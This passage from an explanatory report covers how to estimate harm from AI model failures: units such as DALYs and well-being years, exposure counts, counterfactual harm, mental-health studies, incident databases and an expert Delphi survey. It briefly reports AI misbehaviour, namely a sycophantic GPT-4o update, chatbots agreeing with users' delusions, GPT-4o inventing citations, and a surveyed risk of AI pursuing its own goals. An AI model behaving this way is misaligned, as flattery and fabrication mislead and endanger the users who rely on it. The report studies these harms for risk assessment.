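Any threshold that pairs a number of deaths with a dollar amount implies an exchange rate between them, even if unintentionally. California's threshold implies $20 million per death or serious injury. OpenAI's implies about $100 million per death or grave injury, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. Bostrom and Cirkovic's implies $1 million per death. At OpenAI's rate, a financial loss has to be very large to count as much as deaths do.

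Measuring harm in money gives less weight to deaths in poorer countries, because people there can pay less to avoid a risk, which lowers the value of a statistical life. If that value falls in proportion to income, a death in a country with a tenth of the average income counts a tenth as much as a death in a country with average income. An estimator can avoid this by using one value worldwide, but should say so, because the choice could make the total several times larger or smaller. A monetary total also leaves out losses of things that nobody buys or sells, such as a parent's unpaid care for a child.

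### Disability-adjusted life years

A *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. It puts the two into one total:

*DALYs = years of life lost + (people ill × disability weight × years of illness)*

The disability weight runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (a state as bad as death). The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that measures health lost to hundreds of causes, bases its weights on surveys of tens of thousands of people. Interviewers mostly described two people with different conditions and asked which was healthier. The study gives mild anxiety disorder a weight of 0.03, with an uncertainty range of 0.018 to 0.046, and severe anxiety disorder about 0.5.

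The death of someone with 40 years of life remaining counts as 40 DALYs, and so does severe anxiety that lasts two years in each of 40 people. It is debatable whether these harms are equally bad. Most people in the surveys were judging conditions they had never had, and people who live with a disability often rate their own lives more highly than others expect.

DALYs cover only health. If a model wrongly refuses a family a mortgage, or an AI agent empties a pension account, the DALY total stays the same unless somebody falls ill as a result.

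### Well-being years

Surveys in many countries ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A *well-being year*, often shortened to WELLBY, is one point on that scale for one person for one year:

*well-being years lost = people affected × fall in life satisfaction × years it lasts*

If a fault stops welfare payments to 100,000 people, and their satisfaction falls by half a point for three months, the loss is 12,500 well-being years. The same fault might add nothing to a DALY total. British Treasury guidance values one well-being year at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so analysts can also convert the loss into money.

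Deaths are hard to include in a measure of well-being because the estimator has to choose a neutral point on the scale, where being alive is neither better nor worse than not. The right neutral point can't be determined from a survey, and the choice changes the estimate. If someone whose well-being is 7 dies with 40 years left, the loss is 280 well-being years if the neutral point is 0 and 200 if it is 2.

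Reported satisfaction has other problems. Infants and people with advanced dementia can't answer the question. Two people may both answer "6" and mean different things. And people don't report harms they don't know about, so a job applicant who never learns that a faulty model rejected them may be as satisfied as before.

### Trust, skills, institutions and irreversible losses

Some of the most important losses are hard to measure in any of the four units. If a popular assistant gives dangerous medical advice, some people may stop trusting good advice too, and a few may die years later because they refused a vaccine. Those deaths belong in the total in principle, but it is hard to see how an estimator could trace them. Lost skills are also hard to count, because the harm appears only at the next outage.

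Damage to institutions is even harder to value in money. If a biased model influences 10,000 court rulings, a monetary estimate can include the retrials but not the public's lower willingness to accept later verdicts.

Two failures with identical totals can differ in whether the harm is reversible. If an agent deletes $10 billion worth of records, the harm is different when backups exist than when those were the only copies, though an estimate made on the day might give the same figure for both. Under the EU's definition and OpenAI's criteria, irreversibility is a condition that a harm either meets or doesn't, and this approach seems sensible for estimators too. They can list irreversible losses beside the total and say how likely and how lasting each would be. Inventing a number for lost trust would make the total look complete without making it more accurate.

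### Three events compared

Consider three invented failures:

- **Event A** kills 500 people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years.
- **Event B** costs $20 billion and physically hurts nobody.
- **Event C** gives 50 million people mild anxiety for two weeks.

Event A causes 20,000 DALYs (500 deaths × 40 years each), and Event C causes about 58,000 (50 million people × a disability weight of 0.03 × 2/52 of a year). For losses with a market price, we assume that each of the 500 dead would have earned $40,000 a year, and that one anxious person in 100 misses a day's work worth $200. We value health at $10 million per death, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years lost. For well-being, we assume that the dead had a satisfaction of 7, that the neutral point is 2, and that the anxiety lowers satisfaction by 0.1 of a point.

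| Unit | A: 500 deaths | B: $20 billion | C: mass anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | **500** | 0 | 0 |
| Money, priced losses only | $0.8 billion | **$20 billion** | $0.1 billion |
| Money, with a price on health | $5 billion | **$20 billion** | $14 billion |
| DALYs | 20,000 | 0 | **58,000** |
| Well-being years | 100,000 | Near 0 to 400,000 | 190,000 |

Each event is, or could be, the worst in at least one row. Event B's well-being figure depends on who pays. If governments and large companies absorb the $20 billion, few people will notice. But suppose 400,000 people each lose $50,000 of their savings, and their satisfaction falls by half a point for two years. The loss is then 400,000 well-being years, which makes Event B the worst on that measure too.

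Event C still leads in DALYs at the lowest disability weight in the study's range, 0.018. Its total is then about 35,000 DALYs, well above Event A's. But the weight may not apply at all, because it describes an anxiety disorder, and a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder usually requires about six months of symptoms. If two weeks of worry is not an illness, Event C's total on a strict count is zero.

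Event A passes the 50-person threshold in California and New York, provided the model's conduct is on the list, but falls short of OpenAI's "thousands". Event B passes the $1 billion threshold if the loss counts as property, but is also too small to meet OpenAI's. Event C passes none of the numerical thresholds. It might qualify as a systemic risk in the EU, which considers public health and sets no numerical minimum, but mild anxiety is unlikely to be "serious harm" to any one person's health.

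### Whether small harms should add up

Many people will think something has gone wrong if two weeks of mild worry can outweigh 500 deaths. In DALYs, each anxious person in Event C loses the equivalent of about ten hours of healthy life. By that arithmetic, making 35,000 people mildly anxious for two weeks is as bad as killing one person who had 40 years left to live.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends the intuition behind this objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a man trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him now only if they interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do it however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as the man's.

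Alastair Norcross argued for the other side in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Societies set speed limits higher than the safest level, which saves a great many people a little time but causes some deaths, and hardly anyone thinks this is monstrous. A follower of Scanlon can answer that each driver also gains from the speed and runs only a small risk, whereas the man in the transmitter room is certain to suffer. That answer helps less with an AI failure, because nobody knows beforehand which users it will hurt badly.

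Refusing to add small harms also has the strange result that a large loss counts as harmless if it is spread across enough people. A billing agent that overcharges a billion people by $20 each takes $20 billion from them, as much as Event B costs. Widely deployed models spread harm in this way.

A harm that is small on average may also include severe harm to a few people. If the anxiety in Event C raises each person's chance of dying by one in 100,000, perhaps through suicide or a car accident after a bad night's sleep, 500 of the 50 million will die. Event C then includes a disaster the size of Event A, which an estimator who dismissed mild anxiety as trivial would miss.

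The objection is stronger when it concerns measurement. An error of 0.01 in the disability weight, well within the study's uncertainty, changes the total for Event C by about 19,000 DALYs, nearly as much as all 500 deaths in Event A. The count of deaths has no comparable weakness, so a total made up mostly of tiny harms deserves less confidence than an equal total made up of deaths, even from someone willing to add the two together.

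For this reason, the estimate should include small harms but list them on a separate line, with the number of people affected and the loss per person. A regulator with money to prevent only one of the three events could then see that Event C causes the most DALYs if ten-hour losses count, and Event A does if they don't. The regulator would have to choose between them and give a reason.

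## Estimating who is exposed and who is harmed by the failure itself

Whatever unit the estimator chooses, the total depends on how many people the failure harms. That number is the product of three terms:

*people harmed = people the faulty model reaches × share who use it for something the fault affects × share of those whom the fault harms*

Developers publish figures that help estimate the first term. Estimating the second requires knowing what people do with the model, which outsiders mostly don't know. The third is the hardest to estimate, because some people who are harmed while using a faulty model would have been harmed anyway.

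### How many people use the major assistants

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, and more than 100 million people were paying for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). An estimate for December 2026 that used the October 2025 count would be a third too low, even if its other inputs were correct.

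*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users. *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions the same billion without giving a time period, so a reader could easily compare it with ChatGPT's weekly count. A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, who have about a one-in-four chance of appearing in any given week's count. Adding the two companies' figures would also double-count everyone who uses both assistants. If a fault lasts for one day, the estimate should use the number of daily users, which is lower still.

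Many faults reach only some of a product's users. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that 250 million people use ChatGPT's voice features each week, so a fault in speech recognition could reach at most that many. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can sign in to websites and buy things, but Mediasat reports that only subscribers have them. A payment fault would reach even fewer people, because OpenAI limits its payment service to subscribers on two plans in the United States and asks them to confirm every purchase.

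Narrowing the count by subject is harder, because it depends on surveys that disagree. Suppose a fault affects only people who turn to AI for emotional support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 2,028 British adults surveyed, 8% used AI for companionship or emotional support weekly and 4% daily, so at most 12% did so every week. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, found that 35% used AI for mental health support at least once a week. The American sample left out older people, came from a commercial online panel and answered a different question. In a country with 50 million adults, the British survey suggests that at most 6 million people are exposed, and the American one about 17.5 million.

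### Which firms depend on which model

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, including more than half of the large ones. The share of firms therefore understates the share of workers and customers who are exposed. Suppose an economy has ten firms with 1,000 workers each and 90 firms with 20 each. If five of the large firms and nine of the small ones use AI, then 14% of firms use it, but they employ 44% of workers.

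Business use is also concentrated among a few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, but that total doesn't show how the three divide the market. If they split 80% equally, a fault at one of them could reach up to about 27% of deployments. If one has 60% and the others have 10% each, a fault at the largest could reach up to 60%.

The ranking of suppliers also depends on the measure. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, far fewer than OpenAI's 100 million paying users. But Mediasat reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, while OpenAI brings in $10 billion a quarter. The companies may count customers differently, and Anthropic did not separate consumers from businesses. Still, the gap suggests that Anthropic's customers include more heavy users, probably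 businesses, so ranking the two by number of customers might underestimate the effect of a fault in Claude.

Knowing which AI supplier a firm uses is not enough to estimate its exposure. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, explain that an insurer who scans a company's systems from outside can tell that the company uses Claude, but can't easily tell what for. The scan also doesn't show which other systems the model can reach, whether a third party set it up, whether staff follow the company's own rules, or whether the model helps employees or replaces them. The authors work for CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers and would gain if insurers bought more of it. But they are describing a weakness in the kind of data their own industry relies on, which makes the point more believable.

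Insurers can send the companies a questionnaire, but Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete. A finance director may not know that the payroll contractor has switched to an AI agent. Some employees also use chatbots without their employer's approval and are unlikely to volunteer this.

Suppose a model begins to confuse day and month in dates, and a scan finds 10,000 firms that use it. The scan would look the same whether 5% of them use it to schedule payments, which would expose 500 firms to late or early payments, or 40% do, which would expose 4,000. The loss at each exposed firm depends on whether the model can send the money itself and whether anyone there still keeps a payment calendar.

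A firm's fallback affects its losses even when the AI has not failed. IT-Online reports that Allianz Commercial, a business insurer, uses the term "AI-dependency loss" for an event that AI did not cause but that lasts longer or costs more because the firm relied on AI and had no adequate substitute. For example, a flood might cut off the data centre that runs a haulage company's route planner. If dispatchers could have restored deliveries by hand in one day but the company needs four, the extra three days are an AI-dependency loss. An outsider could not predict that loss without knowing whether the company had kept its dispatchers.

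### Harm that would not have happened anyway

*Counterfactual harm* is harm that would not have happened without the failure. An estimator gets it by subtraction:

*counterfactual harm = harm with the fault − harm the same people would have suffered without it*

Nobody can observe the second quantity, because the same people cannot live through the same month twice. Estimators have to decide what "without it" means, then infer the quantity from other people or other times.

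Suppose a million people ask a chatbot how much of a painkiller they can safely take. The model has a fault, and 1,000 of them end up in hospital. If the model had worked properly, 200 would have. Without a chatbot, 3,000 would have, because many people would have guessed. The fault has therefore harmed 800 people, although the chatbot still kept 2,000 out of hospital. The estimate should use the 800, rather than the 2,000 the developer might prefer to cite or the 1,000 a newspaper might report. If the developer withdraws the model while repairing it, the estimate should also include the harm from losing that protection.

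Comparing users with non-users rarely gives the right answer, because the two groups already differ in other ways. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found that daily AI users were more often men, and were younger, richer and better educated than other respondents. Richer people tend to be healthier, which would make a harmful product look safer than it is. But Bengio and colleagues report that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily, which would make a harmless product look dangerous. Analysts can adjust only for traits that were measured, such as income and age.

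Loss records often leave out AI's role. IT-Online reports that Allianz finds AI's part in a loss hard to identify or attribute, and that insurers may file the loss under cyber, product liability, directors' liability or crime. *AI Catastrophe Risk* describes how Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report costing about A$440,000, in which GPT-4o had invented citations, experts and a legal quotation. A reader could check whether the citations existed, but if GPT-4o had instead weakened the report's reasoning, the government might have followed poor advice and never connected the result with a chatbot.

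Relying on records can also overstate the harm from AI failures. Allianz counts "AI washing" lawsuits, in which shareholders sue a company for overstating what its AI can do, among AI-related losses. These losses need not involve any failure of a model. Adding up every claim that mentions AI will therefore include some harm that no model failure caused, and it will still miss failures that nobody noticed.

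Even a perfect estimate of the total may not identify the victims. In the earlier example of the dosing error, each clinic had about 53 cases of kidney damage a year instead of 50. The fault caused three of them, so the chance that it caused any one patient's injury is only about 6%. Civil courts in many countries ask whether a fault more probably than not caused an injury. No patient with kidney damage at any of the 1,000 clinics would meet that test, although the fault injured 3,000 of them.

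### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known figures on harm among chatbot users estimate how many show signs of a crisis, not how many are harmed. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI gave only percentages, but ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so these come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Bengio and colleagues put the first group at about 490,000, which corresponds to 700 million users.

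A further 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would overstate the total. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, which is a good reason to check them before applying them to today's 1.2 billion users.

Rare signs are hard to count because a small error rate in a very large group produces many false alarms. In a hypothetical case, 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's system detects 80% of them, or 320,000, and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 240,000. The total of about 560,000 matches the estimate, but more than 40% of the people flagged show no such signs. If the system wrongly flagged 0.06% instead, the total would rise to about 800,000, even though the number of people showing signs was the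 same.

The figures also describe a single week. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if different people did each week. Both extremes are implausible, but an estimator cannot turn the weekly figure into a yearly one without knowing how long people continue to show these signs.

Most importantly, 560,000 is an estimate of how many people were in distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Some were ill before they used ChatGPT. Some may have called a crisis line because it suggested one, others may have got worse because it agreed with their delusions, and for many the conversation probably made no difference. The World Health Organization says schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300 worldwide, so 800 million people chosen at random would include more than 2.5 million with the illness. Having a diagnosis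 is different from showing signs of distress in a chat during a particular week, but given that rate, it is unsurprising that such a popular product has hundreds of thousands of users in distress.

A comparison group would show whether users have more psychotic or manic episodes than they would have had without ChatGPT. Suppose 70 in every 100,000 users have an episode in a given week, compared with 60 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use ChatGPT. Across 800 million users, that difference amounts to 80,000 people whom ChatGPT may have harmed. If the rate among similar non-users were 80 in every 100,000, ChatGPT may instead have protected 80,000 people.

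OpenAI cannot make that comparison from its own data, because people who don't use ChatGPT have no conversations for it to examine. Researchers would have to measure both groups in some other way, such as through interviews or hospital admissions. To study a faulty update, though, a developer could run a large A/B test that gives the new version to randomly chosen users. It would need about 1.2 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per 100,000. A developer with a billion users could run a test of that size, though most university researchers could not recruit enough people.

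Even then, signs of distress in conversations could be misleading. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt more comfortable sharing personal information with a model that behaved more like a friend. A faulty update that made a model warmer might therefore lead people to talk more about suffering they already had, and the developer could mistake this for new suffering.

When OpenAI compared answers from different versions of its model, clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide. This is good evidence that the answers improved, but it doesn't measure how many people the worse answers had hurt, since a user may ignore a bad answer or come to harm after a good one.

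### Studies of chatbot use and mental health

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, and that systematic studies were lacking. Other researchers published a large survey in January 2026 and a study of hospital records in October. Surveys compare heavier and lighter chatbot users, so they provide only indirect evidence of the harm from a fault.

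In one of the largest surveys, by Perlis and colleagues, 32% of people who used AI at least daily had symptoms of at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, the odds were 29% higher for daily users. On a scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI once a day scored about 1.1 points worse than people who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.9 points worse, so heavier daily use was not associated with worse symptoms. If AI caused the whole unadjusted gap of six percentage points, 100 million daily users would include 6 million extra people with depression. If the gap exists only because depressed people use AI more often, AI caused none of those extra cases. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit both explanations equally well. The survey began four days before OpenAI released the sycophantic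 GPT-4o update, but it asked about AI in general, so it cannot isolate the update's effect.

What people use a chatbot for may matter more than how often they use it. Perlis and colleagues found a significant link between depression and personal use, but not use for work or school. *Beyond Frequency* found no association between overall use and depressive symptoms among Chinese university students. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for company had slightly more. An estimator who applied one average rate of harm to all users would therefore probably misjudge which users are harmed.

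Following the same people over time can help show whether heavy use comes before lower well-being or after it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, to spend less time with other people in person, and to report slightly lower well-being. The effect was tiny. People whose early use was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use, and early use had no significant direct link with later well-being. More than 60% of the original group did not return, and they may have fared differently. The researchers also measured personal contact and final well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness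 may have led people to see others less, rather than resulted from it.

Hospital records contain the severe cases that surveys tend to miss. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 of these (0.013% of all the patients), a chatbot appeared to have made the psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, but the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18, it had amplified existing symptoms. For those 18, the counterfactual harm is the difference between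 the episode they had and the milder one they would have had without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that their 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's estimates, which include 0.01% for messages showing signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages. They note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but don't claim that the model caused them. More than half of the study period fell after the release, and ChatGPT's audience was growing several-fold, so most cases would have come after it even if every version had been equally risky. The true number of cases may be higher than 28, since a chatbot appears in a patient's notes only if the patient brings it up or the doctor asks.

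In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses a chatbot, so the groups should be alike at the start. The results so far are mostly neutral or favourable. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In a three-week trial in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, people who used a therapy chatbot or ChatGPT had fewer depressive symptoms than people who received nothing. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an app built to improve well-being became less lonely over a semester, and faster than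 the control group. That app encourages people to contact others in real life, so the result may not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is closest in design to what an estimator needs, because it compared versions of one model. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. The 2,028 British adults from their survey each talked to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Friendlier versions made people sadder when the conversations ended, by about six points out of 100. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how any version compares with no chatbot.

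These trials are small, so they would probably miss a serious harm to one user in 10,000. They are good evidence against large harm to most users but weak evidence about rare, severe harm, which could make up most of the total harm after a failure.

### From 700 million users to 70 victims or 70,000

An invented case shows how much uncertainty this leaves. A faulty update reaches 700 million people and gives dangerous answers about combining medicines. Between 0.1% and 1% of them ask something for which the fault matters. Of those, between 0.01% and 1% suffer serious harm because of it. The number of victims would then be:

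| | 0.01% of askers harmed | 0.1% harmed | 1% harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ask (700,000 people) | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| 1% ask (7 million people) | 700 | 7,000 | 70,000 |

The number of users is exact, but the share who ask is uncertain by a factor of ten and the share harmed by a factor of a hundred, so the highest result is a thousand times the lowest.

The extremes are again less likely than the middle. If the two inputs are independent and every tenfold step within each range is equally likely, a Monte Carlo simulation would put about 90% of results between 200 and 25,000, with a median of about 2,200 and an average of about 5,900. But independence is a guess. If many people ask, more of them may be merely curious, so a smaller share may act on the answer.

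The developer could narrow the first range quickly by checking the conversations of a random sample of users. A sample of 100,000 would include between 100 and 1,000 users who had asked about combining medicines, enough to estimate the share fairly precisely. An outsider without access to conversations would have to rely on surveys like those on emotional support, whose estimates differed by a factor of about three.

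Narrowing the second range takes longer, because researchers have to find out what happened to the people who asked. If they followed a random sample of 3,000 and none suffered serious harm, a rate of 0.1% or more would be unlikely, and the highest plausible total would fall from 70,000 to about 7,000.

In practice, some of the 3,000 would probably fall ill for other reasons, so the researchers would need a comparison group. Suppose 7 million people ask, and 0.5% of them would have suffered serious harm over the period without the fault. If the fault raises the rate to 0.6%, 42,000 people suffer serious harm, but the fault is responsible for only 7,000 of those cases. An estimator who skipped the comparison would attribute all 42,000 to the fault, overstating its harm by a factor of six.

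## Estimating how likely a failure is when few have happened

To calculate an expected loss, the estimator multiplies the estimated number of victims by the probability of the failure. There are no documented cases of a failure that killed thousands of people through one popular model, so the estimator has to base that probability on other evidence. Records of smaller incidents help a little, and experts can offer their judgement. The estimator can combine the two in a *scenario model*, a chain of events from a fault to a harm with a number attached to each link.

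### What incident databases count

Several organisations keep databases of reported harm involving AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The number of reports therefore rose about two and a half times in two years. It doesn't follow that the risk did, because the number of reports is itself a product:

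*reports = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents that people report*

ChatGPT grew from roughly 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. If all use of AI grew that fast and people kept reporting the same share of incidents, harmful incidents per use fell by about two-thirds. But journalists were probably also paying more attention to AI. If people became two and a half times as likely to report an incident, the actual number of incidents didn't change. The yearly counts are compatible with both explanations.

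Incident counts also depend on which database they come from. Martin Eling, an insurance researcher at the University of St. Gallen, has compared four databases of AI incidents, and anyone who takes a frequency from one of them should check it against the others. If one database adds an entry whenever a newspaper repeats a story and another merges the repeats, their totals could move in opposite directions in the same year.

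A plain count gives every entry the same weight. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which reached hundreds of millions of people, could be one entry, and so could a single forged video of a local politician.

Databases are more useful when the estimator counts the failures from one kind of trigger and divides by the number of opportunities for it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and one of them made the model sycophantic. That suggests a rate of one in five, but with so few updates the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, since people study GPT-4o's updates because one of them went wrong.

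### What an empty record proves

No chatbot failure has caused a global catastrophe, but this is limited evidence of safety because chatbots have had a mass audience for only about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, then

*probability of no catastrophe in T years = e^(−rate × T)*

Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. If no catastrophe has happened, the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3 divided by the number of years observed, because e^(−3) is about 5%. After four years that is 0.75 catastrophes a year, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one next year. Hardly anyone thinks the danger is that great, but their reasons don't come from the record. Lowering the upper bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

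Counting each model separately doesn't lower the upper bound on the total failure rate. Twenty models in use for four years make 80 model-years, so the bound for each model is 3/80 per year. Multiplying by twenty gives a bound of 3/4 per year for all the models together, the same as before.

Four years without a failure also do little to show which of two estimated failure rates is right. Suppose an estimator thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one failure in ten years or one in a thousand years. The chance of four years without a failure is 67% at the higher rate and 99.6% at the lower one. After four such years, the estimator should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 40%.

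These estimates assume a constant rate, but developers kept changing the models. If we count only the current version's record, and that version came out three months ago, the upper bound is 12 catastrophes a year, which is too high to be useful. The amount of use also changed. Suppose it doubled every year and the risk grew in proportion. The four years then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of use, and next year will contain 16. The upper bound for next year is 16 × 3/15 = 3.2 catastrophes, more than four times the 3/4 we get by assuming a constant rate.

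Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper bound on that risk in the same way.

### The aviation standard

Other industries work with very small probabilities. Murray and colleagues cite a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration standard, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For a single plane that never stopped flying, that is once in about 114,000 years. Chatbots' four-year record gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, or about one per 12,000 hours of operation, which is about 86,000 times the aviation limit.

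No manufacturer could show from flight records alone that a plane fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, that would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, and a fleet of 10,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a century to fly that many. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the plane's parts. If a plane has two hydraulic pumps and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

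That calculation works because engineers can run pumps until they break and can keep the two pumps separate. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and a second copy of it is not an independent backup.

### The MIT Delphi study

When there are too few past failures to estimate a probability from, analysts usually use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists to judge how likely something is. A common form is the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own in later rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous expert, and the later rounds clear up disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions.

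*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of three such rounds, held with 272 experts in September, October and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something without a price, such as democracy or privacy.

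The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. When the experts instead assumed that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the average stayed above 10% for five risks and did not fall below 5% for any.

| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
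|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The assumed measures appear to nearly halve some of the risks, but nobody can tell which measures account for the reduction. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the measures short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

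#### What the percentages refer to

The experts judged whole categories of risk over five years, so none of these figures is the probability that a single model fails catastrophically. Competition between developers, for example, is more a cause of failures than a failure. The category closest to the unnoticed wrong outputs described earlier is false or misleading information, which covers AI systems that inadvertently spread errors. Even for this category, an expert could have reached the catastrophic level by adding up many small failures of different models.

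The money threshold makes this easier. Setting the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per death, compared with $1 million under Bostrom and Cirkovic's thresholds and $20 million under California's. One panellist argued that losses from biased decisions would be extremely hard to keep below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would total $100 billion without any event that most people would call a catastrophe. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, where a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

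Some panellists were also unsure what to compare the harm with. One described a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates function in some groups of patients, so they miss out on transplants and more of them die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that those patients would never get. The panellist asked whether the study meant all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Counterfactual harm is the second of these, and the panel's averages probably mix the two.

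Combining the 18 risks into one probability would also be a mistake. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

#### Who the experts were

The panel for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 members, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They included university professors, policymakers, risk managers from large companies and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America.

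Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or signed up through a public form. The researchers accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

If people who are more worried are also more likely to reply, the survey's average will be too high. Suppose half of the 826 think a catastrophe has a 20% chance and the other half think 5%, so the true average is 12.5%. If 30% of the more worried half reply and 10% of the other half do, the overall response rate is 20%, as in the study, but the average among those who reply is about 16%.

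Experts then rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, which added another round of self-selection. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so no figure in the table represents all 272, though a reader of IDM's press report might assume otherwise. The experts were also not chosen for their forecasting records, and people with good records often give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes.

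#### How far they disagreed

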